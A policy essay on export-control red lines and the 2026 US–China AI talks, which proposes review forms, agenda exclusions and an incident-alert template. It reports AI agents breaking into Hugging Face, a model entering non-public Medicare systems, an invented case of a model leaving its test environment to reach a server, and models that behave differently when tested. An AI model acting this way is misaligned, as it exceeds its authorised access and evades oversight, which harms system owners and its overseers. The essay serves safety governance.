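The Export Control Reform Act goes further for "emerging and foundational" technologies, meaning those essential to national security that existing controls do not cover. Before adding one to the control list, officials must consider:

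- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

They must also give the public a chance to comment. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) applies the three criteria to AI and concludes that hardware controls have limited benefits and that many software controls would be ineffective. She thinks this is why agencies have imposed few software controls.

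The criteria have had little influence on the controls that matter most for AI, because they apply only to this one procedure. The Commerce Department instead used its general export control powers for the October 2022 chip rule, which took effect before the public could comment. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20 by letter. A duty to justify restrictions needs to cover every way officials can impose them.

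The act has no equally demanding procedure for taking items off the list. Exporters can ask for removal on grounds of foreign availability, but they have to show that the country concerned can get a comparable item from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. In one successful case, an industry association petitioned for a review of the control on plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon. In early 2015, the Commerce Department announced that China could already get comparable machines from non-American suppliers. The control ended, though Washington began restricting more advanced etching tools again in 2023.

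It is hard to say how often items are removed, because removals are scattered through years of technical amendments, many of which carry out decisions by the Wassenaar members, and there seems to be no official running count. Some apparent removals are transfers to another list. Under President Obama, officials moved many less sensitive parts from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where they are still controlled, usually under lighter rules.

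A simple quota for removals would probably not last in security policy. In January 2017 Trump ordered agencies to identify two regulations for repeal whenever they issued a new one, but the order exempted rules on national security. A quota would also fit badly because the number of dangerous items changes. A better rule would require reviewers to list everything the line covers at each review, write down why the rival still lacks each item, and remove any item for which they can't give a reason.

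### Two lines that became narrower

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could usually export ordinary software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Three years later a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for about $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

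Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study of the controls on encryption exports. Most members of the study committee had security clearances and heard the secret case for the controls. The committee reported in 1996 that the public could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, and it recommended relaxing the controls in stages. That November, President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. But his order also declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and it barred courts from reviewing questions about foreign availability, so exporters lost the argument most likely to succeed in court.

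They made it in public instead. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the encryption controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The wide range suggests the forecast was speculative, but it gave members of Congress a number to quote. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

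The coalition against U.S. controls on encryption exports was unusually broad. Software companies wanted sales, civil liberties groups wanted privacy, and cryptographers wanted to publish. Daniel Bernstein sued the government after it refused to let him publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech, and the full court agreed to rehear the case. Meanwhile, 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries, including China, after a technical review.

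Commercial satellites took longer because Congress had written the restriction into law. After American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches in the 1990s, Congress moved all commercial satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, and the president could not move them back. European manufacturers began advertising satellites free of American parts. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the American share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The collapse of the telecommunications industry in those years and stronger European competition also contributed to the decline. A later Commerce Department survey estimated the industry's lost sales at between $1 billion and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012.

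Those losses got Congress's attention, but the security departments made change possible. Congress ordered the Pentagon and the State Department to assess the risk, and in April 2012 they reported that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to take them off the list, and new rules followed in 2014. Officials narrowed the red line for allies but kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there.

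Both campaigns depended on companies that could measure their losses. No company loses sales when two governments fail to compare incident definitions, so an industry coalition is unlikely to form around such exchanges. A government that wants to know what it loses when its red lines block them will have to collect the figures itself.

### Outside review

American courts rarely help keep a red line narrow. Cremean finds that they will generally uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge regulations. Bernstein succeeded because the judges could intervene on separate free speech grounds.

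Courts can do more to keep a red line narrow when the law sets a standard of evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a company linked to China's armed forces, which barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. In March a federal judge, who had to decide whether the facts matched the law's definition rather than how dangerous China was, found that this fell short of the "substantial evidence" the law required. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list.

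**Legislatures** can stop an expansion before it takes effect. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that OMB's grants proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. Congress then blocked OMB from finishing the rule, in a temporary spending law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (*The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, Nonprofit Brief, 2026). But the block expires on 11 December 2026, and in November the American Institute of Biological Sciences was still asking scientists to lobby for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, AIBS, 2026). A protection with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win every renewal, so OMB can finish the rule if they lose once.

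**Scientific advisers** can test claims that courts and most legislators cannot judge. JASON, a group of independent scientists, many with security clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked it whether foreign influence threatened basic research. JASON found real problems but reported that their scale and scope were "poorly defined". It recommended treating undisclosed foreign ties as a matter of research integrity and keeping the NSDD-189 rule that fundamental research stays open unless it is classified. The foundation appointed a research security chief in 2020 and later began reviewing sensitive proposals individually, starting with quantum research.

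The government can ignore any such advice it dislikes. The Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons took over the contract. Advisers asked to examine a red line should be funded by a body that did not draw it, and should have the right to publish at least their conclusions.

#### What the WTO panels decided

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed over whether anyone could review such a claim. The question came before a WTO panel when Ukraine complained that Russia was stopping its goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia. Russia replied that this was a security matter and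 that the panel had no power to examine it. The United States supported Russia on that point.

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected Russia's argument that its national security claim could not be reviewed, but held that it could review the claim only in part. Whether an emergency exists is an objective question for the panel to decide. The country largely defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won the case because its conflict with Ukraine allowed it to pass this test easily.

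A 2020 panel ruling showed that the plausibility test could exclude some measures. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. The panel accepted the hiring ban as a way of ending contact. It rejected the security justification for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company pirating the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had no apparent connection to the security interest.

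The United States then lost its own cases in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled that its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and its requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, did not respond to a serious enough emergency. It rejected the rulings, said it would not let the WTO judge its security, and appealed. The appeals body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect. When China challenged the October 2022 chip rule, the United States answered that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement.

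These rules cover trade and would not apply to most safety talks, and the American response shows that a powerful country can ignore them. The panels' test is still useful inside a government, because a reviewer with no authority to decide what counts as a national interest can ask officials to name the interest and explain how the restriction protects it. Barring a discussion of reporting deadlines to protect offensive cyber methods would fail this test, as Saudi Arabia's inaction over piracy did, because the restriction has no plausible link to the interest.

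### Protecting low-risk work in writing

People tend to assume that anything a law doesn't mention is prohibited, so some laws state what is still allowed. Since 2000, a US law has restricted military contacts with China's armed forces that might reveal sensitive knowledge in any of 12 areas, but it exempts search and rescue and humanitarian operations. Under that law, the two militaries held regular disaster-relief exchanges through the 2010s.

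The Wolf Amendment also allows a good deal of contact with China. Cheng notes that NASA can still meet Chinese officials in multilateral settings, and the amendment does not cover the American weather agency or the military unit that warns Beijing of possible collisions in orbit. NASA can also hold bilateral exchanges if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that they pose "no risk" of transferring information with security or economic implications. It must send Congress the agenda, participants, place and time at least 30 days in advance.

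Some exchanges have passed that test, including talks about observing the landing site of a Chinese Moon probe. But almost every exchange of information carries some risk, and each one takes enough work to discourage people from trying. Brian Weeden told The Space Review that the amendment does not ban cooperation but has had the effect of a ban.

China's Moon samples are a good example. China opened its Chang'e 5 samples to foreign researchers in early October 2023, but NASA did not get clearance for its scientists to take part until the end of November, according to *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (2024) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Even then, *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* reports, the American scientist Timothy Glotch could work on a sample only with private funding. It seems unlikely that receiving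 the samples could have exposed any American secrets.

OMB's proposal would repeat the problem on a larger scale. Work with a covered country would need either express permission in law or a finding that the work poses no national security risk and is in the national interest, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, told Zhang that universities would probably limit their foreign work and seek approval only when they had to.

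Clearance works better under the encryption rules. For many products, a company sends the Commerce Department a technical description and may start exporting to most customers after 30 days unless officials object. If officials delay, the export can go ahead, whereas under the Wolf Amendment the scientist loses the project. The same arrangement would suit exchanges on AI governance that a red line does not clearly cover. Named activities, such as comparing published test results, should need no clearance.

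Officials can still read an exemption too narrowly. American sanctions law has protected the free flow of "informational materials" since 1988, but in 2003 the Treasury decided that an American journal needed a licence to edit a paper by an Iranian author. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had already stopped editing such papers. The Treasury reversed itself on the institute's editing in April 2004, and after publishers sued, it issued a general licence that December. A written exemption should therefore give examples and name someone who must answer questions about it by a short deadline, which officials should not be able to restart by asking for another document.

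### Whether reviews invite lobbying and signal weakness

If a review is scheduled, companies know when to lobby, and a rival may conclude that the government's resolve will soon be up for discussion. A security official could reasonably prefer a red line with no review date.

The lobbying objection is right about companies' motives. Companies led both campaigns described above, and their forecasts of lost sales deserved suspicion. But companies also lobby when no review is due, as the reversals over Nvidia's chips suggest, and then they do it in private meetings. A scheduled review can require everyone to argue in writing, and only about whether the restriction still prevents the harm. Lost sales would be relevant to the cost of a red line but not to whether the danger exists. In the satellite case, the Pentagon and the State Department judged the danger, rather than the companies.

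The worry about looking weak is harder to dismiss. Hart wants the Wolf Amendment repealed but accepts that Beijing would see a one-sided repeal as a concession, and would have Congress act only after the two countries had taken a step together. That would make the amendment something to trade, which a red line should not be. A fixed review date avoids part of the problem, because a change made on schedule, for published reasons about risk, is not obviously a response to anything Beijing has done. Beijing might still save its threats for the weeks before a review. Officials can reduce that temptation by keeping reviews away from summits and trade deadlines, and by expanding what is off limits when the evidence supports it. A review can consider tighter controls as well as looser ones. In its first chip rule, for example, the Commerce Department asked the public whether to broaden the controls.

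Reviews also take staff away from enforcement. If a line covers only a handful of items, one official could probably review it in a week or two, provided the office had kept records since the last review.

### A one-page review form

Refusal rates alone can understate how much export controls restrict. In 2019 the Commerce Department denied just over 1 per cent of nearly 33,000 licence applications for goods and returned another 13 per cent without a decision because they were incomplete or unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service notes that exporters often know what officials will refuse and do not apply. A count of refusals should therefore be reported with counts of returned requests and of exchanges that people abandoned before asking.

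The office has to ask researchers and officials about abandoned exchanges, preferably anonymously. The "harms prevented" entry is the easiest to make up, and listing every refusal there would make any red line look successful. The office should instead describe what the recipient could have done with the material, then check at the next review whether the recipient got it elsewhere.

The example below uses invented figures for the rule on cyberattack tests. Someone outside the office that applies the rule should check a sample of the entries before the director signs.

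| Entry | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm the line is meant to prevent | A recipient trains or directs a model to attack networks more effectively |
| Items added | Each item, with the new harm and the evidence | One: simulated power-station networks, after a model learned to attack them |
| Items removed | Each item, and why it no longer needs protection | None so far |
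| Items now available elsewhere | Anything the rival can get without help | Two elicitation methods, both published since the last review |
| Refusals | Number and reasons, with returned requests counted separately | Four refused, three returned |
| Time to clearance | Median and longest, counted from the first request | Nine working days; longest 41 |
| Exchanges abandoned | Number, and how many the rule actually allowed | Eleven, of which eight concerned subjects the rule leaves open |
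| Harms prevented | What a recipient could have done, and whether it got the material anyway | One request for worked solutions refused; no sign that the requester has an equivalent |
| Decision | What to keep, remove or clarify, with a name and the next date | Remove the two published methods; write to institutes about the eight open subjects; explain the 41-day delay; renew the rest for six months |

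## Keeping open talks separate from excluded subjects

After a red line passes its review, officials still have to keep to it in meetings. An American official may want to compare ways of testing AI models while the Chinese official across the table wants chips, and both may have a trade deal to finish that week. Diplomats call it linkage when a government makes progress on one subject depend on another. Linkage can lead a government that badly wants a deal to cross its own red line by offering something it had meant to keep out of the talks. Harmless talks can also end if a government cancels them because it is angry about something else.

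### Channels that broke and channels that lasted

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. Washington said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology controls and was not offering joint work on frontier research. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, still objected to the American restrictions. The exclusion held, since nobody traded anything, but a government cannot stop the other side from raising a subject it has excluded. The two sides issued separate accounts of the talks and held no second round while Biden was in office.

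In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials had met only once, in November 2023, and the nuclear risks they were meant to discuss had not changed. China had also cut off climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

Biden and Xi still agreed, four months after the suspension, that humans must control nuclear weapons. Presidents can make a one-sentence commitment while their officials aren't talking, but someone then has to work out what it covers.

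Some narrow channels have survived much worse relations. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, but said it would still notify Washington of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. Both countries want these notices because neither wants to mistake a test for an attack, and they can send them without meeting or being on good terms. AI incident alerts could last in the same way if the two governments set them up separately from the wider dialogue, so that suspending the dialogue would not stop the alerts.

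The United States and China preserved their science and technology agreement by narrowing its scope. They signed it in 1979 as a framework for research between government agencies. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, while critics in Congress argued that it helped China's armed forces. In December the Biden administration renewed it for five years, but only for basic research. The State Department said the new version would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The renewed agreement also added terms on researchers' safety and on sharing data in both directions.

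The administration would have found the agreement much harder to defend without those exclusions, so the exclusions probably saved joint work in fields that nobody considered dangerous. But the exclusion of AI is blunt. A joint study of how hospitals report AI errors might not count as developing a technology, but an official who wanted to avoid trouble would assume that it did. Talks on AI risk therefore need separate terms.

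### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. The delegations discussed AI guardrails and planned a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Bessent said then that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. The two governments also considered an official dialogue but had not yet formalised it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

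On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The talks went ahead less than two weeks later.

On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Stanciuc notes that reopening those controls had been Beijing's most consistent demand.

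Greer's exclusion was a good red line in that it named the items and he announced it publicly, which would have made a retreat embarrassing. But the same four officials were responsible for both AI and trade, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the AI exchange as part of the economic and trade consultations. The officials therefore had good reason to think about chips even though the agenda excluded them.

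Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi said that on AI the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other. He supported continuing the dialogue and keeping AI under human control. He also asked Washington to handle Taiwan prudently, to give "strategic cooperation" a solid foundation. American officials should not treat that request as a formality, because Beijing had suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan two years earlier.

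The two governments then published separate accounts of their agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue and promised one "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text didn't use it.

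Trump uses "super intelligence" just as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the difference is mostly harmless. But a duty officer on the incident channel who took the term literally might not report an accident with an ordinary model, even if it had done serious damage.

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva.

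Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. At the time of the New York talks, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare earth controls were both due to end on 10 November.

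Six days after the speech, a reporter asked Mao whether an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. Mao criticised closed and exclusive groups but said China and the United States were staying in touch about the meeting (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, and that competition over AI would not affect that agreement. Trump described a broader agreement, telling reporters on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together (Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致*, 2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

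So the talks continued despite an accusation of theft, a rival supply-chain agreement and a new chip rule, all within about ten weeks. That is some evidence that the two governments can keep the subjects separate. But both also wanted a trade deal during those weeks, and cancelling a meeting on AI might have put that deal at risk. The connection to trade may have protected the AI talks. If so, the protection will last only as long as the trade talks go well.

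### What the two governments have settled

It is unclear whether experts held the exchange promised for November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The reported remarks by Bessent and Trump after the summit do not mention a meeting of experts.

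The wording of the promise makes it hard to break. Both texts call the November event the "next" exchange, so the governments seem to have counted their September conversations as an earlier one. Yonhap took the phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If a conversation between presidents is enough, the two sides kept their promise without any specialists comparing testing procedures. A commitment to hold a meeting of technical officials, with a published date, would have been easier to check.

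| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | Who leads it, how often it meets, who attends |
| Incident channel | Either side can quickly report a serious incident involving its models | A channel for AI incidents | Alert threshold, staffing, what happens after an alert |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Absent from the public summary of September's results | Which tests, and what documents |
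| Military AI | No major operation without a human involved | In September, Xi called for human control of AI in general | What counts as "major" and as "involved" |

The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue's purpose match, but the American descriptions of the other three subjects are more detailed. The extra detail may reflect agreement that Beijing hasn't chosen to publicise, or what Washington hopes to get. EconoTimes places testing and human authority on the American side's expected agenda. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

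The missing alert threshold matters most, because an incident could happen before anyone agrees on one. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If agents like those had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have suspected the American government. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the central danger is that, without shared criteria for an alert and an understanding of how to respond, one side may mistake a technical accident for an attack.

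The two governments could adapt a reporting threshold from nuclear safety. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, countries agreed to report an accident if radioactive material had crossed a border, or might do so, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The duty to report depends on the effect abroad, and countries have to share only the details of a reactor's design that help explain the accident. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which kept the most secret subject from blocking agreement on other accidents. An AI version could cover any event in which a model has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm in the other country, regardless of who built the model or how advanced it is.

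### The Board of Trade as a list of what is open

At the same summits, Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade to deal only with goods that neither side calls sensitive. They chartered it in May and put it into operation in September. The board has agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The goods entering the United States are mostly consumer products, and those entering China include some farm goods.

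This is a list of allowed subjects that both governments have to approve. Neither has to explain why it left something off, so the list reveals little about what each considers sensitive. Officials also can't start discussing chips by accident, because chips are outside the meeting's scope. Rare earths, where Washington does want something, stay on a separate negotiating track.

The method's drawback is that the list can be short. Thirty billion dollars is about 7 per cent of what the United States bought from China in 2024, and about a fifth of what it sold there. Tariff cuts on even these goods have taken time. American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that it would produce no agreement under the board, and AsiaOne reports that the cuts now appear to depend on a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

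An AI dialogue could copy the mutual list but not the bargaining. In tariff talks, each side makes concessions to get something back, and $30 billion each way is a fair exchange. Incident alerts can't be balanced this way. If an American model is loose on Chinese networks, Washington should warn Beijing whether or not Beijing has sent an alert of its own that year. A one-for-one disclosure rule would also tempt each side to offer worthless information, or to hold back a warning until the other side had something to trade for it.

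AI subjects are also harder to separate than physical goods. A customs officer can tell whether a box contains a toy, but a conversation about testing standards can turn to an unreleased model in a single sentence. Keeping a meeting within the list therefore takes people and procedures.

### Before the meeting

The agenda should name what is excluded as well as what is open. Greer's exclusion covered hardware, which was enough for a meeting of trade officials. It would not be enough for an exchange on testing, where the likely losses are test questions and methods. An agenda for that meeting might read:

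> *Open:* how each country decides which models to test before release; who does the testing; how testers report uncertainty; what counts as an AI incident.
>
> *Excluded:* tariffs and export controls; unreleased models; the content of weapons and cyberattack tests; unpublished ways of getting past safeguards.
>
> *On any other subject, participants may discuss published information only.*

The last sentence covers anything the drafters forgot to list. It lets participants continue a useful conversation on public material without having to seek permission from home. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested a similar way to begin at a discussion there in October. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan favours "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited information about worrying incidents, some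 of it already public, and add to it over time.

Chinese officials will probably raise chips even if they are not on the agenda, as they did in Geneva. The American side should prepare a one-sentence reply, such as "Our trade officials can take that up", and return to the item under discussion. Walking out would end the meeting over a subject the American side wanted to exclude from it.

Separate delegations keep talks on AI risk apart from trade. The officials who discuss risk should have no authority over tariffs or export licences, so that nobody has reason to bargain with them over either. On the American side, CAISI could supply the testers, with diplomats chairing. Trade officials would meet elsewhere, preferably in a different week.

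Still, there is a case for the September arrangement, because Bessent and He could get decisions from their presidents and a group of testers could not. Chan thinks official backing is essential because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Senior officials could therefore approve the dialogue's terms, leave the meetings to specialists, and return when the terms needed to change. In the meantime, they would not carry messages between the two sets of talks.

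Papers need clearance before anyone travels. The American armed forces already have foreign disclosure officers, who decide what a foreign visitor may see, and an AI delegation could use one. Each side could send its papers and main questions a month ahead. A reviewer would check them against the excluded items within two weeks and mark any passage that had to be removed, rather than reject a whole paper. Sending questions early would also give Chinese officials time to get clearance for anything that might count as a work secret.

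The reviewer should also check the examples. If an American slide about margins of error uses results from a real cyberattack test, the speaker could make the same point with results from a harmless test.

### During the meeting

One person in each delegation should have the authority to stop a discussion. A technical official who knows the excluded material is a better choice than the head of the delegation, because the official will notice sooner when a general question about prompts has become a request for a working method. The head of the delegation will be trying to keep the conversation friendly and will hesitate to interrupt it.

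Stopping a discussion can also reveal information. Suppose a Chinese tester asks whether American models can attack water systems, then power stations, then satellites, and the American official interrupts only at satellites. The Chinese delegation will suspect that the answer about satellites is sensitive. To avoid this, the official has to refuse all such questions from the start, including those with harmless answers. Intelligence agencies do the same when they neither confirm nor deny that a record exists.

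When a question touches an excluded subject, the official should decline to answer it but continue the meeting. If both delegations agree in advance on a routine phrase for this, such as "we will answer that in writing", using it will not look like an accusation. The official then records the question, and a reviewer later decides whether a written answer is possible.

Each side should also record what information its people disclosed, who disclosed it, who received it and who had cleared it. The record should include the other delegation's questions, because a run of similar questions may show what that delegation is trying to learn. Each side should keep its record private and finish it the same day, while memories are fresh.

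An incomplete record can hurt officials who did nothing wrong. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard nuclear material. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee alleged in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs. When such suspicion falls on a whole relationship, people who can show exactly what they said have a better chance of saving the harmless part. A complete record also gives cautious officials some protection against blame, so they have one less reason to refuse the next exchange.

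Besides the private records, the delegations could agree on a short joint note of decisions and dates, which need not be public. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of joint safety rules, and Bessent spoke of human involvement in military operations. Junior officials on either side who had to act on the result would need to know which of these the presidents had agreed to, and in what words.

### A fixed form for incident messages

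An alert has to work at night, between people who have never met, when one side may think it is under attack. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the two countries need designated contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures to establish facts and intentions early. A fixed form would help by including fields for the information the other side needs and leaving no space for what the sender should keep back.

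The invented example below closely resembles a real event. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients.

| Entry | Invented message from Washington to Beijing | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
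| Time | Began about 02:00 UTC on 3 March, ended 09:30 | How the developer noticed |
| System affected | A provincial health statistics server in China | Unrelated tests at the company |
| Cause, as far as known | A model left its test environment; no person directed it at the server | The test's tasks and the model's instructions |
| Present state | The company has shut the model down | The company's security design |
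| What the recipient can do | Replace one named password and close one named connection | How the model found them |
| Next contact | Update within six hours, with the duty officer's name | Nothing |

The fifth entry is the hardest because the server's owner can't repair it without knowing how the model got in, but a general account of how the model finds such openings could help an attacker. The example names the particular weakness and leaves out the method, but that won't always work. If the model used a flaw in widely used software, naming the flaw to Beijing would give Chinese hackers a chance to use it before others could repair it. Washington would then have to warn the software's maker no later than it told Beijing, and the form should allow it to send only "disconnect this server now; details will follow".

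The recipient may not believe the message. A government that had launched a cyberattack could describe it as a runaway model, and nothing in the form would expose the lie. But the recipient can check facts in the message, such as the times and the affected server, and a sender caught lying once would be unable to use the channel to report a real accident. An honest alert could also embarrass the company involved, so both governments should treat a message as a warning, not an admission of fault.

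Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that an alert system was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. Written messages between duty officers avoid part of the problem because they can arrive even if a minister refuses a call.

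Regular tests would help more. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 have exchanged test messages every hour. A weekly test between Washington and Beijing would soon show whether anybody was on duty, and would give both sides practice before a real alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for a habit of talking before it is needed. At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Duty officers on the AI and military channels should have each other's numbers, since a suspected attack on a network will reach the armed forces quickly.

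The governments also depend on companies for the facts, and Lim and Kok say the plan lacks private-sector involvement. An American duty officer can't warn Beijing about an accident that the developer hasn't reported. The American side had reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That would involve sharing much more than an alert does, and it would need its own exclusions, because a laboratory's file on an attack may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it.

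### Whether separation is possible

Even a well-run channel depends on both governments believing that safety talks are about safety. George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main obstacle. Chinese scholars similarly complain that American talk of security conceals a policy of containment. They can cite Bessent, who in May tied Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead and in November called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

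The complaint is stronger for some subjects than for others. If American officials urged Chinese laboratories to stop publishing model weights, the advice might be sound, but it would also remove cheap competitors to American products. A Chinese official couldn't tell whether safety or commerce was the main motive, and perhaps the Americans couldn't either. An alert about a runaway model is much less ambiguous, because Beijing loses nothing by receiving it. Sun Chenghao similarly thinks the channel requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

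Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, favours keeping technical exchange separate from negotiation. At the Brookings discussion he said that experts could improve safety practices without binding limits on either country. His examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Both approaches reduce linkage, because experts who aren't negotiating have no concessions to offer. But Sheehan's subjects are closer to unpublished research than Lewis's, and need much more careful clearance.

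Washington's reasons for holding talks can alarm Beijing. The former officials whom Chow describes value the dialogue partly for what it shows about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can value it for the same reason, and each government's security services will assume that the other's delegation includes someone there to gather intelligence. This is a reason to prepare the talks well, but a weak reason to refuse them. When both sides speak from cleared papers, each learns roughly what the other chose to reveal, and a government that believes it learns more from the talks than the other side does should welcome them.

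The opposite worry is that participants will say nothing useful. Geneva is a warning, since no second meeting followed the first. At Brookings, Chan and Sheehan discussed two results that would count as progress in November: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents as they cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. The governments had announced the second in principle, but as of 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff it.

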